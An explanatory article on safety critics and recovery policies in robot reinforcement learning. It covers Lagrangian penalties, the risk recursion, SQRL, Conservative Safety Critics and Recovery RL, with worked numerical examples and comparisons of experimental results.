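# Learned safety critics and recovery policies for robot reinforcement learning

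## What are safety critics and recovery policies?

Safety critics and recovery policies are used to keep a robot from doing damage while it learns or carries out a task. A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how much harm is likely to follow if the robot takes a given action in its current situation. A recovery policy is a second controller that takes over when that estimate gets too high and returns the robot to a safer state. Both come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward.

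*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If the only signal is a reward for delivering the carton, the robot tries many movements, and some of them knock the carton over. The carton may break, and the robot can't gather more experience until somebody wipes up the milk and puts a carton back. Unlike a program learning a video game, the robot can't fail and restart without limit. It also starts out not knowing which movements tip the carton, so it needs a way to learn about spills without causing very many of them.

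### States, rewards and costs

At each time step the robot is in a state *s* (where its arm is, where the carton stands) and takes an action *a*, such as a small movement of the gripper. A policy is the function that maps what the robot observes to the action it takes. Each step brings a reward *r*, and a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. The Q-function is the total discounted reward to expect if the robot takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on:

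Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E stands for the average over everything that might happen next. If the robot earns a reward of 10 for delivering a carton three steps from now, and γ is 0.9, that reward contributes 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

A constraint violation is an event the robot must avoid, such as a collision, a spill or excessive force. Each step has a cost *c*, which is positive when a violation occurs. Thananjeyan and colleagues use 1 for a violation and 0 for everything else, because people can supply a yes or no more easily than a graded score. A Q-function that uses this cost in place of the reward is called a safety critic, or safety Q-function. If every attempt ends at its first violation and there is no discount, the critic's value is the probability of a violation. A value of 0.3 means that three in ten such attempts will end in a violation.

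### A budget for harm

The usual way to state the whole problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, C(π) for its expected total cost, and d for a budget. The task is then to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

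The budget applies to an average, so if d is 0.1 tipped cartons per attempt, a policy that tips one carton in every ten attempts meets it. That may be tolerable for milk, but not for a motor that breaks the first time its torque exceeds the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues treat limits that must hold at every step as a stricter kind of constraint, which engineers often enforce with a mechanism outside the learning process.

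The most common way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian penalty. It subtracts the excess cost from the reward, multiplied by an adjustable weight λ:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

In practice the policy trains on the reward r − λc at each step, while a second update moves the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C(π) − d))

Here α is a step size. The weight rises while cost is over the limit, falls while cost is under it, and never goes below zero. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret it as the penalty for a violation. A fixed weight is hard to choose well. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports tests of fixed weights on a simulated drone, with cost scaled so that 1 just meets the limit. One weight led to a cost of 18.18 and another to 0.00. Weights that were too small made the limit ineffective, and weights that were too large needlessly lowered reward.

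Some invented numbers show the update at work. Suppose a delivered carton earns 10 and the robot has two ways to pull. A fast pull delivers the carton in 70% of attempts and tips it in the other 30%. A slow pull delivers it in 52%, tips it in 5% and otherwise runs out of time. The budget is 0.1, α is 5 and λ starts at 2. The fast pull scores 7 − 2 × 0.3 = 6.4 and the slow pull 5.2 − 2 × 0.05 = 5.1, so training settles on the fast pull. After one batch of attempts, with a measured cost of 0.3, the update gives

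λ ← 2 + 5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 3.

When λ is 3, the fast pull still scores higher, and it does so until λ passes 7.2. That takes six batches. At 100 attempts a batch, the robot tips about 180 cartons in that time. When λ reaches 8, the slow pull scores higher, but its cost is under budget, so λ falls by 0.25 a batch. Four batches later λ is 7, and the fast pull scores higher again. The cycle then repeats, with one fast batch for every four slow ones. The average cost is exactly 0.1, so the policy meets its budget on average, but the robot still tips 30 cartons in every fifth batch.

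Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found the same pattern when training a simulated four-legged robot, with cost and weight swinging up and down throughout. Because the weight accumulates past excess cost, it responds late. They added terms to the update for the current size of the excess and its trend, which damped the swings considerably. However, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report that this version still oscillates and often violates its constraints. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing a Lagrangian method with a hard safety filter, since a policy may break its constraints while the weight is still adapting.

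### Predictor, rule and response

A Lagrangian penalty shapes what the policy learns, but it doesn't intervene when the gripper is about to hit the carton. Methods that do intervene have three parts: a predictor of harm, a rule for when to act on the prediction, and a response. Control engineers use nearly the same division for safety filters, which are modules that check each action at run time and replace or correct unsafe ones. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter as a monitor, an intervention scheme and a fallback policy.

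The rule is often just a risk threshold, such as intervening when the critic's value exceeds 0.2. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that most filters work in this all-or-nothing way and that researchers have given much less thought to the intervention itself. Responses vary more. The robot can reject the action and draw another from the same policy, correct the action slightly, hand control to a recovery policy, or stop. Training can also use the prediction to change the policy itself.

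| Family of methods | Predictor | Rule | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian penalty | Average cost of recent attempts, or a safety critic | Raise the weight while cost is over budget | Change the training |
| Action rejection | Safety critic | Value above the risk threshold | Draw another action from the same policy |
| Recovery policy | Safety critic | Value above the risk threshold | Hand over to a second policy |
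| Correcting safety filter | A function whose sign marks safe states | Action would break the safety condition | Use the nearest action that satisfies it |
| Failure predictor | A model that reads the policy's internal features | Score above an alarm threshold | Stop, back up or ask a person |

The choice of response affects how the robot moves, even when the predictor stays the same. Wang and colleagues compare switching to a fallback with correcting the action. Switching leaves the task policy alone until the robot reaches the edge of the safe region, so in principle it interferes least. But if the task policy keeps heading for that edge, control switches back and forth and the robot jerks. Correction searches at every cycle for the safe action closest to the one the task policy proposed, which produces smoother motion.

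Each part can also fail by itself. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) says a working filter needs fresh state estimates, answers within the control deadline, and available safe alternatives. A critic can correctly judge that a milk carton is unsafe after it has tipped past its balance point, when no action can prevent a spill. Experimenters who compare complete methods therefore learn little about which part produced a gain unless they hold one part fixed. Thananjeyan and colleagues held the critic fixed for most of their rival methods, which received the same pretrained critic and differed in how they used it.

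### Large pretrained policies

*Recovery RL* trained a new policy for each task. Many robots now use a vision-language-action policy, or VLA, a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a language instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers start with a network that has learned from images and text on the web, then train it to imitate recorded robot demonstrations (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*). OpenVLA, an openly available example, has 7 billion parameters and learned from 970,000 recorded robot trajectories (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Pure Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models*). Many VLAs output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, all at once, so the robot moves more smoothly and runs the policy less often.

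This changes the safety problem in several ways. Imitation involves no reward or cost, so the original training distinguishes a gentle grasp from a rough one only through what the demonstrators happened to do. Retraining billions of parameters is expensive, and Li and colleagues note that developers usually leave the visual encoder, which processes camera images, fixed or nearly so to preserve what it learned from the web. These concerns have led to interest in methods for a frozen policy, a trained policy whose weights no longer change. Action chunks mean that a critic has to judge a whole sequence, because a harmless first movement can lead into a harmful fifth. The critic also has to work quickly, since a correct warning is useless if it arrives late. *ShieldVLA* (2026) points out that labels are scarce too, because camera recordings rarely come with a safety score for each step.

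Harm is harder to define when a policy handles many tasks. For example, a robot should not tilt a bottle while carrying it across a kitchen, but it must tilt the bottle to put it in a wine rack. Even so, the survey *Physical AI* gives a reason to use separate modules: an enforcement mechanism can restrict a general-purpose policy to the narrower range of situations in which someone has checked its safety.

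### Failing the task and violating a constraint

VLA research mostly reports success rates, which are a poor guide to safety. A robot can do damage while completing its task, as when it delivers the milk but sweeps a jar off the shelf. It can also fail to complete the instructed task without harming anything, as when the slow pull runs out of time. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) therefore sorts every attempt into safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure.

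In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often robot policies complete tasks unsafely. They replayed simulated rollouts (recorded attempts at a task, from start to end) and checked them against up to eight constraints. Violations included applying a contact force above 200 newtons, pushing a bystander object more than 5 millimetres, and tilting a carried object more than 15 degrees. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, but 18–28% of their rollouts were still unsafe. In a harder set of kitchen tasks, 38–56% of the successful rollouts broke at least one constraint.

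The absolute rates depend on the thresholds Fan and colleagues chose, and they caution that the simulator's contact forces are partly artefacts. In one kitchen task, taking an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful rollout of every policy violated at least one constraint, which may be due more to the task or the constraint than to the policies. The ranking of policies mostly survived moderate changes to the thresholds, so the gap between success and safety does not depend on one particular threshold.

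Task failure and constraint violation are somewhat correlated. Across 18,000 rollouts, 58% of the failures broke a constraint, compared with 22% of the successes. But successes were far more common, and 3,324 of them were unsafe. These figures imply that about 3,000 rollouts failed, some 1,700 of them with a violation. Even a failure predictor (a model that estimates during a rollout whether the task will fail) that was always right would therefore flag only about a third of the unsafe rollouts. Anyone proposing one as a safety device needs to account for the other two thirds. Failure predictors and safety critics are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

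### Inside the objective or beside it

Thananjeyan and colleagues object to putting safety into the main policy's objective because the policy must try new movements to learn the task, and avoiding violations discourages that exploration. *VLSA* (2025) also criticizes SafeVLA, which trains a VLA under cost constraints, for treating safety as a soft goal and enforcing no definite limit at run time.

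There is also a good case for training the policy itself to act safely, since it then needs no second controller, threshold or extra computation at run time. Fan and colleagues collected 607 pairs of successful rollouts, one safe and one unsafe in each, and trained a strong vision-language-action model (VLA) to prefer the safe one. Its share of safe rollouts rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average, with a slight loss of task success. However, the result covers only one set of simulated tabletop tasks, and nearly one rollout in ten was still unsafe. Older results on small policies are mixed. In *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of simulated robots, Lagrangian methods had the best safety record overall but struggled to learn the task on robot arms. Hierarchical methods, which split the controller into levels, did well on both reward and safety on those arms.

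The central question is whether a robot should learn safety in a separate module or as part of the main policy's objective. Some methods combine the two. *ShieldVLA* learns a safety critic, then uses it during training to decide when the policy should pursue reward and when it should practise recovery. "Separate" can therefore refer to the predictor, the response or both, and the evidence may favour different answers for the predictor and the response.

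## How does a critic learn to predict a future violation?

A robot's cost signal reflects only the current state. A carton that has fallen over has a cost of 1, but a carton leaning and about to fall has a cost of 0, the same as one standing upright. To warn in time, a safety critic has to connect the fall with the lean, and the lean with the pull that caused it. It learns these connections through a recursive equation that expresses the risk at one step in terms of the risk at the next.

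### The risk recursion

Thananjeyan and colleagues attach the cost to the state, so *c* is 1 only once the robot is already in violation. They also give costs their own discount, γ_risk. With costs in place of rewards, the Q-function becomes

Q_risk(s, a) = E[c₀ + γ_risk c₁ + γ_risk² c₂ + …]

Suppose that every attempt ends at its first violation. If c₀ is 1, no further costs can follow, so the total is 1. If c₀ is 0, the first term drops out, and the rest equals γ_risk times the same total counted from the next state s′ and the next action a′. One equation covers both cases:

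Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ_risk E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

The factor (1 − c) sets the future term to zero once a violation has happened. E averages over the states the action may lead to and the actions the policy may take there.

Ending the attempt when a violation occurs fits the milk example, where work stops until somebody cleans up. It also keeps the score between 0 and 1. If the attempt continued with the carton on the floor, each further step would count as another violation. With γ_risk at 0.8, the total would approach 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5, which is too large to be a probability.

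With no discount (γ_risk = 1), the score is the probability of a violation, as before. Lower values make distant violations count for less, so a violation that is certain to happen in *k* steps scores γ_risk to the power *k*. On one navigation task, Thananjeyan and colleagues set γ_risk to 0.8 and the risk threshold to 0.3. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps then scores 0.33 and triggers a response, but one six steps away scores 0.26 and doesn't. Their settings for the other tasks give two to eight steps of warning, which would be too late for a robot that needs ten steps to stop.

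### Training the network

With only a few states, a table could hold all the scores. Joint angles and camera images have far too many possible values for that, so a neural network estimates the score from the state and action. The robot stores each step it takes as a record (s, a, s′, c). For each record, training computes a target from the right-hand side of the recursion,

y = c + (1 − c) γ_risk Q̄(s′, a′)

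and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error (Q_risk(s, a) − y)². The same action may lead to different outcomes in different records. The score that minimises the squared error is then the average of their targets, so the expectation in the recursion comes from the data, and nobody has to model the robot's physics.

Q̄ is the target network, a copy of the critic that changes more slowly. Without it, every update to the critic would also shift the targets, and errors could compound. On most of their tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues moved the copy 0.5% of the way towards the current critic at each update.

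### Whose behaviour does the critic evaluate?

A small example shows how the scores depend on the policy. A robot has two safe states, A and B, and C is a violation. In A it pushes and moves to B. In B it can push again, which leads to C half the time and otherwise returns it to A, or it can retreat, which always returns it to A. Let γ_risk be 0.8, and suppose that the policy always pushes. C scores 1, and the recursion gives

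Q_risk(B, push) = 0.8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × Q_risk(A, push))

Q_risk(A, push) = 0.8 × Q_risk(B, push)

Putting the second equation into the first gives Q_risk(B, push) = 0.4 + 0.32 × Q_risk(B, push), so pushing at B scores 0.4 / 0.68 = 0.59. Pushing at A scores 0.8 × 0.59 = 0.47. A retreat from B leads to A, where the policy goes back to pushing, so the retreat scores 0.8 × 0.47 = 0.38.

Training reaches these values gradually. If every score except C's starts at 0, the first pass raises B-push to 0.40, because half of those pushes end in C. The next pass raises A-push to 0.32, which raises B-push to 0.53, and so on.

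Now suppose the policy always retreats at B. It never reaches C, so pushing at A and retreating at B both score 0. Pushing once at B and then returning to careful behaviour scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

| State and action | Score if the policy always pushes | Score if the policy retreats at B |
|---|---|---|
| B, push | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| A, push | 0.47 | 0 |
| B, retreat | 0.38 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.3, the critic for the pushing policy forbids everything, including the retreat. Nothing is wrong with the retreat itself. It scores 0.38 because of what the policy does afterwards. The critic for the careful policy forbids only the push at B. If a filter is going to block that push anyway, the useful scores are the ones that describe the robot's behaviour with the filter switched on. (The critic measures only risk, of course. A robot that shuttles between A and B forever is safe but gets nothing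 done.)

The example also shows why γ_risk is usually well below 1. At 0.99, the three scores for the pushing policy are 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, which are too close to distinguish the actions well. Thananjeyan and colleagues saw this in their navigation tasks, where setting γ_risk too high spread risk over so much of the map that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart. At 1, all three scores are 1, since a robot that keeps pushing eventually reaches C. For the careful policy, the recursion at 1 requires only that A-push and B-retreat have the same score, so any shared value satisfies it and training cannot correct a bad initial guess.

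### Safety Q-functions for RL

The critic determines which actions the filter blocks, and blocking them changes the behaviour that the critic evaluates. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) therefore train the critic and a filtered policy together. Their method, Safety Q-functions for RL (SQRL), treats failures as acceptable during pretraining but not during fine-tuning.

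In pretraining, the robot learns an easier task where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator or a supervised laboratory. People only have to recognise a failure, such as a fall or a dropped object, after it happens, rather than specify in advance which actions are dangerous. The policy learns by soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards variety in the robot's actions as well as success at the task, so the robot fails in many different ways.

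The robot's records include the nearly random movements of its earliest policies. A critic that learned from all of them would rate a careful action as dangerous because reckless ones came after it, which is the problem in the left-hand column of the table. Srinivasan and colleagues instead train the critic on a small store of recent attempts that the robot makes with the filter on. During pretraining, the robot looks for actions that score just below the threshold, because these give the critic the most information about where the boundary lies.

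Their implementation departs from this plan by taking the next action a′ in the training target from the unfiltered policy, because the critic starts out so pessimistic that the filter would reject most safe actions. This may well help early in training. But in the example above, a retreat looks dangerous because the critic evaluates the unfiltered policy, so this choice could bring back some of the pessimism that the fresh attempts should remove.

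The filter uses rejection sampling. The robot draws several candidate actions from its policy, discards those that score above the threshold and picks from the rest, favouring those more probable under the policy. If no candidate passes, it takes the one with the lowest score. In the experiments, these last-resort actions mostly steadied the robot, but they limited the reward it could earn in the rest of the attempt. The fallback also prevents a deadlock in the A-B-C example. Every action scores above the threshold under the pushing policy, but at B the retreat has the lower score, so the robot retreats. Retraining the critic on this behaviour then lowers the scores to those in the right-hand column.

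In fine-tuning, the robot starts from the pretrained policy and learns a harder task. The filter stays on, and the policy's objective gains a Lagrangian term,

ν (ε − Q_risk(s, a))

where ε is the threshold and ν an adjustable weight. The term teaches the policy to propose actions that pass, which leaves less for the filter to reject. SQRL is therefore a mixture of the two approaches to safety, with a separate module at run time and a penalty inside the objective.

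Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks, with a default threshold of 0.1 and a γ_risk of 0.7. In a navigation task, an agent with noisy movements could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer route around them. Its fall rate during fine-tuning was 1%. In the second task, a four-legged robot called the Minitaur learned to run at 0.3 metres per second and was then fine-tuned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, and about three times as often when trained with plain SAC, which has no safety critic. In the last task, a five-fingered hand learned to rotate a cube by 90 degrees in pretraining and 135 degrees in fine-tuning. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method tested, but plain SAC rotated it better. The paper acknowledges that the safety policy can be overly cautious on this task.

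These figures exclude failures during pretraining, which matter if pretraining happens on a real robot. The threshold controlled how much risk the agent took. The agent went around the lava pits at 0.05 and between them at 0.2.

The paper also proves that the discounted probability of failure stays below the threshold throughout fine-tuning. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that pretraining covered every state and action the robot will meet, and that a safe action is always available. It also assumes that any action that can cause a failure does so with a probability above the threshold. Srinivasan and colleagues make these assumptions only for the analysis.

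The assumption about probabilities excludes small risks that add up over time, which can be serious when γ_risk is low. With γ_risk at 0.7, a robot with a 1-in-21 chance of falling at each step scores exactly 0.1, the default threshold. Over 100 steps, its chance of falling is more than 99%. A low score from a heavily discounted critic means that the next few steps look safe, but the risk over the whole attempt may still be high.

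### Conservative Safety Critics

SQRL needs somewhere to fail. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, do without a separate pretraining task, so the robot relies on its critic while the critic is still learning. The direction of an error then matters a good deal. If a risk estimate is too high, the robot misses a good action. If the estimate is too low, the robot tries the action and may fall. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore push the critic towards overestimating risk, by adding a term to its loss:

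α (E_data[Q_risk] − E_policy[Q_risk]) + ½ E[(Q_risk − y)²]

The second part is the usual squared error. Minimising the first part lowers the scores of actions in the robot's records and raises the scores of actions that the current policy would take in the same states. If the policy mostly repeats recorded actions, the two effects nearly cancel. If it favours an action that the robot has rarely tried, that action's score rises. Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapted this from conservative Q-learning, which learns from a fixed set of recorded data and lowers reward estimates for unfamiliar actions. They reversed the sign to raise risk estimates instead. The weight α sets the strength of this effect, and values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 gave nearly the same performance.

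The robot again filters its actions by rejection sampling, with up to 100 draws. The threshold is (1 − γ) times the gap between χ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and the failure rate in the previous round of attempts. If χ is 3%, 1% of recent attempts failed and γ is 0.99, the threshold is 0.0002. The robot takes the candidate with the lowest score whether several pass or none does. Taken literally, this rule picks the same action whatever the threshold is. The limit χ still affects the robot through the policy's training, which includes a Lagrangian penalty based on the critic and keeps each new policy close to the last.

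The main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that a newly updated policy fails. With high probability,

P(failure) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ m/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the error from estimating the failure rate on a limited number of attempts, and Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates risk. The last term accounts for the change in the policy, where δ limits the size of an update and *m* is the largest average change in risk that the new policy's actions cause in any state.

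The bound is useful only if the overestimate Δ is large enough to offset the last term. The experiments used a γ of 0.99 and a δ of 0.01, which makes the last term about 1,400 times *m*. To cancel it, Δ has to be about 14 times *m*. The paper's worst-case value for *m* is 2, so Δ would have to be about 28, but the critic's output never exceeds 1. The formula shows whether each quantity raises or lowers the risk, but it doesn't give a failure rate that an engineer could rely on.

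Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested their method on five simulated tasks: steering a point past traps, steering a car past traps, pushing an upright block without toppling it, pushing a block without crossing a boundary, and walking on four legs. It reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task reward. Two of the methods they compared it with, a constrained policy method and an ensemble of 20 critics, also eventually got close to zero failures, but took longer. The results come from four training runs per method, and the walking robot started with a controller that could already stand.

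Even with χ at zero, the robots still failed quite a few times. Bharadhwaj and colleagues mainly blame the critic's errors early in training, which their theory doesn't precisely capture. They add that the theorem only limits the probability of failure, so some failures will still occur. More basically, a robot that learns only from failure labels has to fail a few times before it can learn what to avoid. After about 500 episodes, average failures dropped below the specified limits. On the car task, giving the critic 1,000 labelled steps in advance significantly reduced failures during training.

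### Why the estimates go wrong

A critic learns to predict violations from examples of them, but a robot that behaves safely produces few. In one of Thananjeyan and colleagues' tasks, a gripper has to lift a block without toppling its neighbours. Only 363 of the 20,000 steps they recorded for pretraining contained a violation, even though they steered the gripper towards the block and added random noise to make it knock things over. A network that output 0 for every state would match the immediate violation label in 98% of those steps. Their method still performed much better on this task with pretraining than without it, and needed only about 1,000 recorded steps to do well. As the policy improves during training, it tends to produce fewer new violations for the critic to learn from.

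The recursion adds a problem, because each target contains another estimate. Suppose two actions both have a true risk of 0.2, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. The estimates are right on average, but the lower of the two is 0.1 three times out of four. If a policy picks the action with the lower estimate, the average estimate for the action it picks is therefore 0.15. This estimate becomes part of the target for the previous step, so the error spreads to earlier steps. Rejection sampling has the same problem, since a robot that takes the lowest score among 100 candidates will tend to pick an action whose risk the critic has underestimated.

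*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias in two established methods, including the improved Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues. It compared the critics' estimates with the actual discounted costs, averaged over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low during training in several environments. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports severe underestimation and poor compliance with the cost limit in a Lagrangian version of SAC.

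This is compatible with the excessive pessimism that Srinivasan and colleagues describe, because the two errors have different causes. Scores are too high when the critic evaluates reckless behaviour that the robot has since abandoned, and too low when the policy selects the actions with the lowest estimates. The same critic could make both errors in different states, so raising or lowering the threshold would not fix the problem.

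A changing policy makes both errors harder to remove. If the robot in the example stops pushing at B, the true risk of pushing at A immediately drops from 0.47 to 0, but the critic's score stays at 0.47 until further training lowers it. Underestimation is more dangerous, as when a robot learns a faster movement while its critic's low scores still describe the slower one. The methods from 2020 try to keep the critic matched to the current policy. SQRL trains its critic on recent attempts, and Conservative Safety Critics limits how far the policy moves in one update. Thananjeyan and colleagues train two critics on the actions that the robot executed after filtering, and use the higher estimate to guard against underestimation.

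### What later work kept

SQRL and Conservative Safety Critics, both from 2020, include no experiments on physical robots. Later researchers kept the basic recursion for cost but changed much of the rest of the method. Recovery RL, also from 2020, made an early change by handing control to a recovery policy instead of resampling the action. Reachability critics estimate whether any behaviour could still prevent a violation, so they no longer depend on what the current policy would do. Resampling has returned in work on VLAs, where a critic can rank several candidate actions from a pretrained policy.

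Some later methods still make the critic overestimate on purpose, but more selectively. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces the cost estimate with an upper confidence bound, which adds a margin that grows with the critic's uncertainty. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), a method for learning from recorded data, trains the critic to give estimates above a set level for actions that are unsafe or missing from the data.

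Gao and colleagues raise the estimates only near known trouble. Their method stores the unsafe states that the robot has recently visited and adds an extra cost *c*ᴵ to any state that resembles them. The training target becomes

y = c + β cᴵ + γ Q(s′, a′)

where β sets the weight of the extra cost. If the critic's estimate is too low, β goes up, and if the estimate is too high, β goes down. They report significantly fewer violations than rival methods at a comparable level of reward. The adjustment needs a true value to compare the estimate with, and nobody knows that value during training. Gao and colleagues substitute the discounted cost that they measure in attempts by the current policy. When violations are rare, a small sample of attempts may contain none, and the measured cost will then be zero even if the policy is not safe.

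## How does a recovery policy take control?

When an action is rejected, SQRL draws another from the same policy. If that policy has learned only one way to reach for the milk, a hasty pull, then every new draw will be a variation of it. Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al., 2020) instead switches to a second policy. The task policy maximizes reward, with no penalty for risk in its objective. The recovery policy searches for the action that the safety critic scores as least risky, regardless of the task.

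### Staged accidents

Training starts from a set of recorded steps that includes constraint violations. The recordings don't have to show the task being completed. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the robot at random points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. Between 2% and 17% of the recorded steps contained a violation, depending on the task. They argue that a person can supervise staged violations, whereas an untrained policy's violations can happen anywhere.

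The critic trains on these records with the risk recursion, and the recovery policy trains on them too. Both are therefore in place before the task policy takes its first step. From then on, every step follows the same routine:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The critic scores that action in the current state.
3. If the score is at or below the risk threshold, the robot executes the action. If the score is higher, the recovery policy supplies a different action and the robot executes that one.
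4. The robot stores two records of the step in two separate buffers.
5. The task policy, the recovery policy and the critic all train on stored records.

The recovery buffer holds the state, the executed action, the cost and the next state. It initially contains the staged accidents, and it supplies the training data for the critic and the recovery policy. The task buffer starts empty and holds the state, the *proposed* action, the reward and the next state.

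Control returns to the task policy as soon as it proposes an action that passes, so a recovery can last one step or many. The rule never checks the recovery action, so a badly trained recovery policy may replace a risky action with a worse one.

### Why the task policy learns from its own proposal

When the recovery policy steps in, the recovery buffer stores the action the robot executed, while the task buffer stores a different action that was not executed. Thananjeyan and colleagues do this deliberately and call it relabelling.

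Suppose the gripper is holding the milk carton and a slow pull from here is worth 5. The task policy proposes a fast pull, whose value is wrongly estimated at 7. The critic's risk score for the fast pull is above the threshold, so the recovery policy eases the gripper back instead. Backing off and returning take two extra steps, so with a discount of 0.9 per step, the outcome is worth 0.9² × 5 = 4.05. The relabelled record assigns this value to the fast pull. After enough such records, the fast pull's estimated value falls to 4.05, below the slow pull's 5, and the task policy switches to the slow pull.

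Without relabelling, the record assigns 4.05 to easing back, which the task policy never proposed. The robot never executes the fast pull, so nothing corrects that action's estimate of 7. The task policy keeps proposing the fast pull, the recovery policy keeps blocking it, and the carton stays in the fridge. In the block-lifting task, Recovery RL without relabelling rarely succeeded.

Relabelling in effect trains the task policy in an altered environment, where a dangerous action has the same effect as a recovery action. Proposing a dangerous action there wastes time but does no harm. The task policy may therefore learn less caution than one would expect from its record, and it could act unsafely if an engineer later switches the recovery policy off. The altered environment also changes whenever the critic or the recovery policy updates, even in the middle of an attempt. The paper's informal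 argument that the task policy keeps improving assumes that this environment stays fixed after pretraining, but the method keeps changing it.

Relabelling suits soft actor-critic, the algorithm that trains the task policy, because it can learn from any policy's actions. Many walking robots train with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which estimates each update from actions that the current policy chose. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) argues that relabelled steps bias PPO's updates. They clearly do if the update credits the task policy with actions that the recovery policy picked. The bias is less obvious if the record holds an action that the task policy sampled, because in the altered world that action did lead to the recorded outcome.

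Their remedy is to leave the recovery steps out of the part of the update that adjusts the policy:

∇J = E[(Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)) × total reward]

The sum includes only steps where the task policy was in control, but the total reward still includes what the robot earned during recovery. The sum omits recovery steps because changing the task policy's weights does not change what the recovery policy does in a given state. In simulations of a four-legged robot called Ant, the full method reached a fixed level of success in all ten runs, while a version without the masking reached it in two. The proof covers rules that switch when the robot leaves a region set by the designer. Recovery RL's rule also depends on the proposed action, so the proof does not directly apply to it.

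### Two ways to find a safer action

Thananjeyan and colleagues built the recovery policy in two forms. The simpler one is a neural network that takes the state and outputs one action. Training uses the critic's gradient to adjust the network's weights so that the action gets a lower score from the critic. They chose a version without a bonus for varied actions because they did not want the recovery policy to explore.

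The other form plans ahead. It first learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. At each step it then looks for the sequence of actions that minimises the total predicted risk,

Σ Q_risk(ŝₜ₊ᵢ, aₜ₊ᵢ)

where ŝ is a state predicted by the model and the sum covers the next 5 to 15 steps, depending on the task. For tasks without camera images, the planner samples 400 sequences, keeps the best 40, samples again around those, and repeats the process for five rounds. The robot executes the first action and plans again at the next step. For images, the dynamics model works on a compressed version of the picture.

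Both forms did well in the navigation tasks, but planning did much better in the two block-lifting tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning is less sensitive to errors in the critic, though they did not test this directly. The explanation is plausible because descending the critic leads to the lowest score, which may well be an underestimate, as with rejection sampling. A planner adds up scores over several predicted states, so one bad estimate matters less. But it has to run about 2,000 sequences through the dynamics model before every recovery action, and errors in that model also affect its plans.

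A planner can also take the task into account, though Recovery RL's planner does not. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) compares a trained recovery policy with a planner that samples action sequences and predicts both reward and constraint violations for each. The planner discards the sequences that fail a safety threshold and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward from the rest. Such a planner would try to get the milk out while backing away from the spill.

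### The experiments of 2020

The simulated tests covered six tasks, with ten training runs per method on each. In three, a point had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. In the fourth, the robot had to navigate a maze using only camera images. In the other two, a gripper had to lift a red block without tilting any block by 15 degrees or more. In one of these, a second arm kept moving in and out of the workspace.

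Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with unconstrained training and with five earlier ways of handling constraints. All of the methods used soft actor-critic for the task policy.

| Method | How it handles risk | Uses the pretrained critic? |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian relaxation | Penalises the critic's score, with an adjustable weight | Yes |
| SQRL | The same penalty, plus rejection of risky actions | Yes |
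| Risk-sensitive policy optimization | The same penalty, with a weight that falls to zero on a schedule | Yes |
| Reward-constrained policy optimization | Subtracts the weighted critic score from the reward | Yes |
| Reward penalty | Subtracts a constant from the reward at each violation | No |
| Recovery RL | Hands control to the recovery policy | Yes |

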